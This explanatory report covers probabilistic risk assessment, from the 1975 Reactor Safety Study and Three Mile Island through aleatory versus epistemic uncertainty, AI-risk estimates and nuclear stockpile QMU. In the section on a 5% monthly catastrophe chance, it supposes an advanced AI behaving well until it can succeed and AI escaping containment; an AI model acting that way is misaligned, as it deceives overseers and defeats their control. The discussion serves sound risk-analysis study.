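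A single assumption can change the model's results a great deal. The analysts assumed that exposed people would get good hospital care, in which case a radiation dose of 510 rads would kill half of them. With minimal care, 340 rads would kill half, and Lewis and colleagues estimated that about three times as many people would die. They also noted that nobody had properly planned how to provide the good care that the analysts assumed.

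### Carrying the uncertainty through

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so analysts often describe each one with a range of values and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose each of the three numbers in the first event tree (0.01, 0.1 and 0.05) has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. In the worst case within those ranges, all three are off by a factor of three in the same direction, and their product is off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about seven of the truth. (This assumes each error follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 1975 analysts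 used lognormal distributions almost everywhere.) But if one overconfident expert supplied all three numbers, the errors probably aren't independent, and a factor of seven is too narrow.

The simulation also shows why analysts need to specify whether a "best estimate" is a median or an average. The median result is 0.00005 per year, but a few very high results pull the average up to almost twice that. The 1975 study gave medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers mistook them for averages and so underestimated the predicted failure rates.

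### Drawing the exceedance curve

With a frequency and a loss for each scenario, the analyst can draw the exceedance curve. Going back to the invented plant with independent pumps, assume three scenarios:

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Loss | Frequency of a loss at least this large | Contribution to expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 0.1 | $1 million | about 0.11 | $0.1 million |
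| Broken pipe, but a pump works | 0.01 | $50 million | about 0.01 | $0.5 million |
| Both pumps fail and gas escapes | 0.00005 | $100 billion | 0.00005 | $5 million |

The fourth column gives the exceedance curve, calculated by adding up the frequencies from the most damaging scenario down, as before. A loss of at least $1 million happens about once in nine years, a loss of at least $50 million about once in a century, and a $100 billion loss about once in 20,000 years. This curve has only three steps, but a real assessment has many more scenarios, so its curve is smoother. Repeating the calculation for each run of a Monte Carlo simulation gives a family of curves like the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

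The expected loss is $5.6 million per year, and about 89% of it comes from the rarest scenario, a gas release. The plant's own accounts would almost certainly not show this, because the chance of a gas release over 30 years is only about 0.15%. They would probably show an average loss of $0.6 million per year or less. If the pumps share a power supply, the expected loss rises to $50.6 million per year, but the accounts would look the same.

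### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the 1970s, American officials had estimates of how bad a reactor accident could be, but only expert opinion on how likely it was. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then in charge of nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

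The AEC commissioned a new study in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine of the AEC, and it took 60 people three years. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's short history of the project, explains that some officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors operating, that meant a chance of 1 in 200 each year. They expected most of these accidents to kill nobody, because the containment building and other barriers would hold back most of the radioactive material. For the more serious accidents, they gave these points on the exceedance curve:

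| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest number calculated) | about 1 in 1 billion |

The worst case was almost as deadly as the one from 1957, but the team now estimated its probability. They said the probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of four.

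The executive summary stated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was, but this comparison left out people who would die of cancer years later. At a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the team estimated fewer than 10 early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand cases in total.

### What the reviewers found

People disagreed about whether the probabilities were too high or too low. An NRC staff review of the 1974 draft judged them generally too conservative, meaning too high. Outside critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC set up the Lewis group in 1977. The group included both past critics and past defenders of the study. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its uncertainty was "greatly understated". Lewis repeated this on television,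 in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

Their clearest example was a common-cause calculation of the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to insert. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures also affected the other two rods, it would be 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The team had no good evidence for choosing one average over the other, or for treating 1 in a million as an upper limit. Lewis and colleagues thought it better to give only upper and lower bounds in such cases.

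They also objected that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. For example, one of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors lacked this device in 1975.

Some of the errors overstated the risk. The team did not account for operators improvising during an accident, although operators had improvised during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

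The reviewers found it harder to judge whether the study had missed any important accidents. No list of scenarios can be complete, so they asked whether the missing ones could at least double the total risk. Some thought the missing scenarios would multiply the estimate by a small factor at most. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could show this for such a complex machine.

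Even so, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They trusted it most for comparing the importance of different accidents. The study had already found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it where it applied.

The NRC accepted the findings. In its *Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (January 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA where the data were good enough.

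### Three Mile Island and after

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators had stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling.

The accident combined an interruption to normal operation, a small loss of coolant, and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave them too little attention in its research and regulation. A regulator who had ignored the study's totals but acted on its ranking of causes would have focused on these three.

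The accident is harder to reconcile with the total. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years that NRC staff had counted is about 3%. If the true rate was five times higher, at the top of the team's stated range, the chance is about 15%. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but this one fits better with the wider uncertainty that the Lewis group wanted. The accident caused no immediate deaths, as the team had expected of most core melts.

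The NRC later replaced the study with a larger assessment called NUREG-1150. NRC documents from 1989 describe a special committee of American and foreign experts set up to review the new assessment. The committee was a response to the kind of weak peer review that Lewis and colleagues had criticised.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that nuclear plant risk studies assumed ageing caused no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers. The studies also assumed that pressure vessels could not fail, even though the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had closed because its vessel had become brittle. The group argued that workers made mistakes far more often than the studies assumed. Each of these assumptions would make the calculated risk too low, but the examples do not show by how much.

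### From a distribution to a decision

Rasmussen's team left it to society to judge how much risk to accept. Regulators have since set limits in several ways.

In aviation, the limits apply to "failure conditions", such as the loss of all control over an aircraft's steering. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft manufacturers, gives these limits:

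| Severity | Worst effect on people other than the crew | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion or less |

This looks like a risk matrix with numerical bands, but engineers usually have to analyse the more serious failures in detail to show that they meet the limit. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from the goal that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours. About 100 different failure conditions could each cause an accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

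The total risk can be high even if every failure condition meets its limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will total 90 million flight hours. One catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause nine accidents on average. Keeping the total lower requires either fewer of these conditions or much lower probabilities for most of them.

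The FAA supplements the calculation with other requirements. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable that failure seems. It also considers it currently infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and maintenance workers, so manufacturers must show that people will notice a fault and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it. For evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability for each failure, because too many different emergencies are possible.

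In 1986, the NRC adopted two safety goals for nuclear power plants. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths from the plant's operation, compared with cancer deaths from all other causes. According to the *Reactor Safety Study*, an American's chance of dying in an accident in 1969 was about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, the first goal allows a chance of about 1 in 1.6 million per year. The goals are not legally binding, and the NRC combines PRA results with engineering judgement in its decisions.

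Limits for dams can apply to the whole exceedance curve. The US Army Corps of Engineers plots the yearly frequency of failures that would kill N or more people. For existing dams, its guideline is that this frequency should not exceed 0.001 divided by N. A failure killing 10 or more people should happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and one killing 1,000 or more no more than once in a million years. A regulator especially averse to large disasters could draw a steeper line. The 1975 estimates for a single reactor would fall below the Corps's limit by a factor of at least 100. But those estimates count only early deaths, and the comparison depends on how accurate their probabilities are.

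British safety law also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation that meets a numerical limit must still make any available improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British regulators apply this rule mainly between the two nuclear thresholds mentioned earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year.

In the invented plant, giving the backup pump its own generator would make the two pumps independent and reduce the expected loss by $45 million per year. If the generator cost $50 million, the company would clearly have to buy it. Suppose a second improvement would then halve the remaining frequency of gas releases, reducing the expected loss by another $2.5 million per year, or $50 million over 20 years. If it cost $60 million, it would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test, but the company would probably still have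 to make it because $60 million is not grossly disproportionate to $50 million.

This rule depends on the difference between two estimates, so a fairly large error in both can leave the decision unchanged. If earthquakes were three times rarer than the analysts thought, the generator would still save $15 million per year and pay for itself in under four years. A fixed limit is more sensitive to error, because the same mistake could move a plant across it.

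## Why separate chance from lack of knowledge?

Even when analysts estimate that a plant will release poisonous gas once in 20,000 years, nobody can tell whether the accident will happen this year, and the estimate may still be wrong. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance, *aleatory*, and the second, which comes from lack of knowledge, *epistemic*. The National Academies trace the terms to the Latin for a dice game and the Greek for knowledge.

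Two coins show the difference between chance and lack of knowledge. One is fair. The other, which nobody has tossed yet, was drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for either coin, so someone betting on a single toss has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The fair coin has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. The unknown coin has about a 17% chance, because it may well be one that nearly always lands heads. Each toss of the unknown coin is also evidence about its bias, so one head raises the chance of heads on its next toss from 50% to 82%. After a head from the fair coin, that chance is still 50%.

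The distinction affects what a decision-maker should do. The National Academies give the example of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm about a nuclear attack. Testing can establish how often this happens, but not whether it will happen tomorrow. More research may help if officials don't know the false alarm rate, but if they know the rate and it is too high, they need a better detector.

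### A 5% chance of catastrophe in a month

The AI researcher David Krueger used to argue that if running an AI system for one month had a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years had about a 95% chance. He multiplied the chances of surviving each of the 60 months and subtracted the result from one: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. He later noticed that this is correct only if the system poses a fresh 5% risk every month.

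The 5% could instead express doubt about whether the system is safe at all. Suppose there is a 95% chance that it is harmless and a 5% chance that it would destroy the world on its first day. The risk over five years is then still 5%, and anyone alive on the second day can conclude that the system is harmless. There are also cases in between, such as a system that is probably harmless but would take a few months to cause a catastrophe if it were dangerous:

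| What lies behind the 5% | Risk in the first month | Risk over one year | Risk over five years | Risk in the next month, after surviving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent 5% chance every month | 5% | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| A 5% chance that the system is dangerous and acts at once | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| A 10% chance that the system is dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe each month if so | 5% | 10% | 10% | About 1 in 74,000 |

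Somebody who knew only the first-month figure could not tell these cases apart.

Survival is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have done harm by now. Krueger warned that an advanced AI might behave well until it was in a position to succeed. If a dangerous system would wait two years before acting, a year without trouble leaves the 5% unchanged. Risk does accumulate for systems that start out safe but have a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous, for example by escaping the computers meant to contain them, and Krueger still gave these cases a lot of weight.

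Readers of Krueger's post replied that he should be asking whether the periods are independent, not whether the uncertainty comes from chance, and he accepted the correction. One described a system with good values that fails on 1% of all possible questions. Nobody knows which questions these are, so the uncertainty is epistemic, but the risk still grows with use. Over 100 unrelated questions, the system has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Another reader imagined an AI whose values are set by chance only once, when it is first switched on. That risk is aleatory, yet it stays at 5% however long the system runs.

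A reader who maintained computer systems added that new hardware and software tend to fail soon after launch, so most of the risk over five years may fall in the first few days.

Lack of knowledge still matters, because it often means that events can't be treated as independent. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) explains that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that engineers who overlook this can misjudge how reliable a system is. The tosses of the unknown coin are independent for someone who knows its bias, but not for someone who is still finding it out. Similarly, if the main doubt about 60 copies of an AI system concerns their common design, the copies are probably all safe or all dangerous, rather than 60 separate risks, much as two pumps on one power supply tend to fail together.

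### Two loops

*Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) treats an epistemic quantity as having a fixed but poorly known value. Each possible value gives one curve in a family like Kaplan and Garrick's. Analysts usually generate the family with two nested Monte Carlo simulations.

Suppose a developer wants to know how much damage criminals might do with its new model. In this invented example, at most one attack can succeed per year. The analysts aren't sure how likely a successful attack is, and consider three values possible: 0.1% per year (with a probability of 60%), 1% (30%) and 10% (10%). They are more confident about the damage. Every successful attack costs at least $10 million, half cost at least $100 million, and a tenth cost at least $1 billion.

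The outer loop picks one of the three attack rates at random, in proportion to its probability. The inner loop keeps that rate fixed and simulates, say, 100,000 separate years, using chance to decide whether an attack happens in each year and how much it costs. The share of years with losses above each size gives one exceedance curve. The program then returns to the outer loop, picks a rate again, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. With only three possible rates, the curves fall into three groups:

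| Yearly chance of a loss of at least | If the attack rate is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% | Mean of all curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1.36% |
| $100 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.68% |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.136% |

A real assessment has many more uncertain inputs, and the curves spread into a band. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* plots such a band for a cracked pipe, using 100 outer and 100 inner trials. Each outer trial gives a thin grey line, which analysts call a "hair", showing the probability that the pipe has leaked by a given time.

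### Reading the family of curves

The mean curve combines both kinds of uncertainty into one probability for each size of loss. Someone making a single decision about the coming year who cares about expected loss should use it. In the example, the mean chance of an attack is 1.36%. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 10% attack rate, although the analysts think this rate is probably wrong.

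At least half the curves lie at or below the median curve, and at least half at or above it. Here the median is the curve for an attack rate of 0.1%, so the median chance of an attack is less than a tenth of the mean. The median describes a typical possibility, but it does not depend on how bad the worst ones are. If the analysts replaced the 10% attack rate with 50%, the mean would rise to 5.36% and the median would not change. Documentation on CRAN, a software archive for the programming language R, recommends the median as the point estimate from a two-loop simulation, but it is a poor choice for a decision that depends on rare, severe losses.

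The 95th percentile shows how high the risk could plausibly be. At least 95% of the curves lie at or below it, and here it is the curve for the 10% attack rate. A regulator would use it to require 95% confidence that a developer meets a limit.

The choice of figure can change the verdict. If the limit on the annual probability of a $1 billion loss is 0.2%, the model passes on the median (0.01%) and the mean (0.136%) but fails on the 95th percentile (1%). If the limit is 0.1%, it also fails on the mean. A regulator that sets a risk threshold therefore also needs to specify which figure must meet it.

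Testing can narrow the range of possible attack rates. If further tests convince the analysts that the rate is not 10%, the mean chance of an attack falls from 1.36% to 0.4%, and the 95th percentile falls from 10% to 1%. But if the true rate is 1%, criminals still have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding each year, and no amount of testing can show in which year they will succeed. To reduce that chance, the developer has to change something, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model.

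New evidence can also widen the family. The National Academies point out that research may uncover previously unrecognised sources of uncertainty. Evaluators might discover an attack method that the analysts had left out, and so become less sure of the attack rate. This would be an improvement, because the earlier confidence was mistaken.

Two loops handle some kinds of ignorance better than others. The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on reactor risk, divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness. The attack rate is a parameter, so the outer loop can vary it easily. The outer loop can also switch between models if the analysts have more than one. It can't draw a scenario that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't account for errors in the risk analysis itself unless someone adds an allowance for them.

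### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates tried to apply parameter uncertainty to AI catastrophe, which he defined as an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. He started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. For instance, building AI with the right goals must be difficult, and people must fail to stop the AI that results. Bates asked readers of three internet forums how likely each condition was, and 42 answered.

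He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why astronomers see no signs of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's estimate at random. It then multiplied the estimates to get a probability of catastrophe, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

Just over half the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Most results are low because one low estimate is enough to make the product small, and no high estimate can make up for it. For example, six estimates of 60% give a risk of about 5%. If one of them is 10% instead, the risk falls below 1%. Changing another to 100% raises it only to about 1.3%.

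Bates gave 1.6% as his headline figure. This is the geometric mean of the odds across 5,000 results, found by converting each probability to odds, averaging on a logarithmic scale, and converting the average back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.6%.

Critics objected that the headline figure of 1.6% was not the probability of catastrophe. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The critic was right, because if each simulated result represents a way the world might be, the overall probability is the ordinary mean of the results, just as the unknown coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

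Some commenters defended the geometric mean of odds as a way to pool forecasts from different people, and it has a good record at that. But this does not justify using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe across a range of possible worlds. The figure was also sensitive to outliers, rising to about 7% when Bates removed the top and bottom 10% of answers for each step.

Another objection was that the simulation treated a person's six answers as unrelated. A commenter imagined two forecasters, one who gives 10% for every step and one who gives 99%. The first thinks the risk is one in a million and the second about 94%, so the average is 47%. If the simulation mixes their answers step by step, the average drops to 2.6%. Most of the mixtures combine low answers from one forecaster with high answers from the other, a view that neither holds.

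Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers:

| Summary of the results | Answers mixed at random | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | About 9.6% | About 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | About 2.3% |

Mixing the answers reduced the ordinary mean by almost half. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. It may be tolerable for his broad claim that the results are skewed, but it is too large for a decision that depends on the mean.

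Commenters also complained that a model in which six things must all go wrong leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe. Bates agreed that the model's structure needed separate study. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a related criticism of an analysis that counts four layers of protection against AI catastrophe. There may be just two if one layer exists only when another does.

The answers were also opinions from volunteers who were already interested in AI risk. The spread of their answers measures their disagreement, which may be larger or smaller than the uncertainty the evidence justifies.

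Bates's more lasting point was that a middling average can hide very different possibilities that call for different responses. He compared this to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. The average risk of fire might justify expensive insurance, but it is better to find out who wired the house, then either relax or replace the wiring. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists Bates among the winners who shared $225,000 for work on AI timelines and risk.

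### Where the line falls

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the modeller decides whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory. She calls it epistemic if she sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she does not. Helton and colleagues use the weather during a chemical plant accident as an example of randomness. Someone choosing a site for the plant years ahead has to treat the weather as chance, but an operator with tomorrow's forecast can predict much of it.

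An AI evaluator might send a model the same harmful request 1,000 times, count how often it complies, and treat each reply as a matter of chance. A researcher who could trace why the model complied might be able to predict some of those replies. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) describe a common convention in which aleatory uncertainty means variation in a large population. That definition works for valves, but it isn't clear what population a new frontier model belongs to.

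How analysts classify an uncertainty can change their results. In the criminal attack example, they could move the choice of attack rate into the inner loop, so that every simulated year gets its own rate. All the curves would then coincide with the mean curve. The mean chance of an attack would still be 1.36%, but the 95th percentile would fall from 10% to 1.36%, although the analysts had learned nothing. A developer could therefore meet a demand for 95% confidence by relabelling its ignorance as chance. Similarly, in the University of Waterloo's pipe example, two versions of the calculation agree on the mean but have very different upper and lower bounds.

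Analysts can protect against this by running the calculation under both classifications. PNNL, an American national laboratory, did this in a reactor study to test whether its conclusions would hold under a different classification. If they do, the decision doesn't depend on which classification is right.

### Is one probability enough?

On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone should expect an event given what they know. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* says Bayesians hold that a single probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, whatever its source. A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected loss next year needs only the mean curve. The calculation is the same whether a 1.36% probability of an attack reflects chance or lack of knowledge.

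Krueger's example does not refute this, because a Bayesian would also reach a single probability for the five-year risk, 95% or 5% depending on the model. But to calculate it, she has to know which part of the risk recurs each month and which doesn't. She also needs this distinction to predict what she could learn from a test. The sensible compromise is to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate while building the model and combine them only for a specific decision.

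A National Academies panel was sceptical of the distinction when it reviewed guidance on earthquake hazards. The guidance cited a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. The panel replied that the theorem does not show how to separate them in practice, or how to make decisions once they are separated.

Combining the curves is controversial too. University of Bristol slides on flooding show five exceedance curves for water depth, each based on a different possible climate. The slides then combine the curves into one by giving each a weight between 10% and 30%, a step they call "quite contentious". The weights are judgements, and the combined curve doesn't show how much the result depends on them.

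### When no set of weights is defensible

Sometimes analysts know little more than a quantity's range. Suppose they can say only that the attack rate is between 0.1% and 10% per year. They could treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a mean of about 5% and a 9% chance that the rate is below 1%. They could also treat ranges with the same *ratio* between their endpoints as equally likely, so that the rate is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The mean is then about 2.1%, and the chance that the rate is below 1% is 50%. Both distributions seem equally neutral, and the analysts have no evidence to choose between them, but the first gives a mean more than twice as high.

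Interval analysis avoids the choice. As Helton and colleagues explain, it assumes only that each quantity lies within a stated set, and calculates the lowest and highest possible results. If the attack rate is between 0.1% and 10%, and between 2% and 20% of attacks cost at least $1 billion, the yearly chance of such a loss is between 0.002% and 2%.

If the whole interval lies below a risk threshold, the developer can make a strong case for release without defending any probability distribution. If the threshold falls inside the interval, interval analysis can't determine whether the risk is above or below it. The intervals also widen quickly when analysts multiply several uncertain quantities, and choosing the endpoints still requires judgement.

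Evidence theory falls between intervals and ordinary probabilities. It lets analysts assign weight to a range without dividing that weight among the values inside. Suppose they assign 40% of the weight of their evidence to attack rates below 1% and 30% to rates above 1%. The remaining 30% comes from tests too crude to distinguish between the two. The *belief* that the rate is below 1% is 40%, because only that much evidence directly supports it. The *plausibility* is 70%, because the inconclusive 30% is also compatible with it. To give a single probability, analysts would have to divide the inconclusive 30% between the two ranges.

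People disagree about whether such methods are necessary. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a growing view among engineers that probability is right for chance but ignorance may need a different method. *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*, a paper on assessing American nuclear weapons, reports that some specialists consider the alternatives essential when information is scarce, while others accept only probability. It predicts that probability and intervals will remain the most common methods, but describes a role for evidence theory when information is limited.

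That paper also cites a rule from weapons assessment that assessors need positive evidence that a weapon will work, not just a lack of evidence that it won't. In evidence theory terms, the rule requires both high belief and high plausibility. If a developer applied it to AI, a brief evaluation that found nothing dangerous would count for little, because a dangerous model could easily have passed it.

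## How is a nuclear stockpile assessed without test explosions?

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Since then, its weapons scientists have had to find positive evidence, without full tests, that the weapons work. Three national laboratories share the task. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia handles most other components, such as the firing system. Every year the three directors must tell the Secretary of Energy whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing. The National Academies' *Overview*, which opens a 2009 review requested by Congress, describes this duty.

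Before the directors write their letters, the engineers responsible for each warhead analyse it, and several groups check their work, including a "red team" with members from outside the laboratory. A separate panel advises the head of US Strategic Command, who reports to the Secretary of Defense. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy then write to the President about the state of the stockpile and whether testing is needed.

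In 2001 the laboratories began to use quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares an estimate of how far a weapon is from failing with how wrong that estimate could be. The congressional audit office GAO (2006) reported that the agency in charge of the weapons programme had endorsed QMU as its main method of assessment.

### Gates, margins and uncertainties

Assessors first list the stages that a weapon must get through to work, called performance gates, and choose a measurable quantity for each. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) reviews the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. It illustrates a gate with a petrol engine. A spark that is too weak does not ignite the fuel, but once the fuel ignites, it releases about the same energy however strong the spark was. A graph of energy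 released against spark strength therefore has a "cliff" at the weakest spark that works. The engine's designers need to know where this cliff is and how far from it the engine normally runs.

The National Academies illustrate the remaining steps with a detonator. Experiments show that it needs 100 volts to fire, and that individual detonators differ from this by up to 5 volts. The firing system delivers 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M is the distance between the normal value and the failure point:

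M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts.

The uncertainty U combines the possible errors in both values:

U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts.

M/U is about 3.3. Even if the firing system delivered its lowest voltage (140) to the most demanding detonator (105), the detonator would fire.

Engineers can check these figures by firing many detonators. They can't do the same with a whole warhead, so for the nuclear stages they estimate M mainly from computer simulations, and U from simulations, smaller experiments and expert judgement. The most important gate comes between a warhead's two stages, where the first explosion must be strong enough to set off the second. In the 2007 assessment, this was the only measure to which the laboratories explicitly applied QMU for each warhead. They had not yet applied it to safety, security or human error.

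*National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) sets out the original standard. Experts keep a "watch list" of credible ways a weapon could fail, and M/U must be well above 1 for every item. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for beginners at Livermore, associates ratios above 3 with high confidence and asks for more detailed study when the ratio is below 2. It also tells assessors to use the worst conditions a weapon might meet. If cold weakens a component, for example, they should calculate its ratio at the lowest temperature it could experience.

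The method has led to practical changes. Eardley and colleagues found that M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes they heard about. One component's ratio was too low, so its designers chose a change that would raise it considerably while slightly lowering the ratio elsewhere. Los Alamos made two design changes to the W88, a warhead with a small margin because its designers had wanted a high yield for its weight. Assessors can also track M/U as a part ages and replace the part before the ratio gets too low.

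### What a ratio of 2 can mean

Suppose a component fails if some measure of its performance is below 100. The best estimate is 130 and U is 15, so M is 30 and M/U is 2. If 15 is the largest possible error, the true value is at least 115 and the component cannot fail. If larger errors are possible, the probability of failure depends on how common they are:

| What the 15 represents | Probability of failure |
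|---|---|
| The largest possible error | 0 |
| Two standard deviations of a normal distribution | About 3 in 100,000 |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | About 2.3% |
| Twice the scale of a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom | About 1.4% |

The normal distribution is the bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. The Student distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so large errors are more common. Its "scale" measures its width and is 7.5 here, the same as the standard deviation in the second row. The two curves are similar near the centre. Half of all errors are smaller than about 5 under the normal distribution and about 6 under the Student distribution. With only ten or twenty measurements, analysts often couldn't tell which curve the errors followed, yet the component is roughly 400 times as likely to fail under the Student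 distribution.

This difference is partly due to the Student curve being wider overall. If the analysts narrow it until about 95% of errors are smaller than 15, as in the second row, the probability of failure is still about 0.4%, more than 100 times the figure for the normal curve.

According to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, U meant two standard deviations at Los Alamos in 2007 and one at Livermore and Sandia. If errors were normally distributed, an M/U of 2 meant a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 at Los Alamos and 2.3% at Livermore, about 700 times as high. Los Alamos and Livermore also defined the weakest acceptable first-stage explosion differently, so they disagreed about where failure began.

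M also has more than one definition. Eardley and colleagues define M as the distance to failure minus U. In the example, this definition reduces M to 15 and M/U to 1, although the component is no more likely to fail.

There are also several ways to combine errors. In the detonator example, the National Academies add 10 and 5 to get 15 volts. Raboin treats each uncertainty as a standard deviation, adds the squares of independent ones and takes the square root, because independent errors partly cancel. For the detonator, this gives U = √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 volts and raises M/U from 3.3 to 4.5.

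The National Academies committee called the inconsistent definitions unnecessary and confusing. It approved of the laboratories using different methods to estimate uncertainty, since they could then compare the results. Los Alamos changed the inputs to its simulations to see how much the predicted yield varied, while Livermore tried to build a single model that explained past tests of many designs.

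### The ignored tails

Timothy Wallstrom of Los Alamos made a more fundamental criticism in *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*, a 2011 talk with the same main title as the evidence theory paper cited earlier. Assessors who treat U as a firm limit assign zero probability to any larger error. Wallstrom considered this the worst possible assumption about the tails, because it always underestimates the risk from them.

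He gave an example of a system with four gates that passes the test even though it works only 83% of the time. The figure follows if the errors are normally distributed, U is two standard deviations, and M is barely larger than U in both directions at every gate. Each gate then has a 95.4% chance of working, so the chance that all four work is 0.954⁴ ≈ 83%.

The test can also be too strict. Suppose one quantity has four independent sources of error, each with a standard deviation of σ. If assessors allow 2σ for each source and add them up, U is 8σ, and a margin slightly below 8σ fails. But because the sources are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is only 2σ. The margin is almost four times that, and the component works about 99.99% of the time.

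These examples are less damaging to the laboratories than they first appear. Combining errors as Raboin does avoids the second problem. The first system has ratios only just above 1, whereas the laboratories want them well above 1. If M/U were 2 at each of its gates, the system would work more than 99.9% of the time with normal errors, but only about 89% of the time with the Student distribution from the table.

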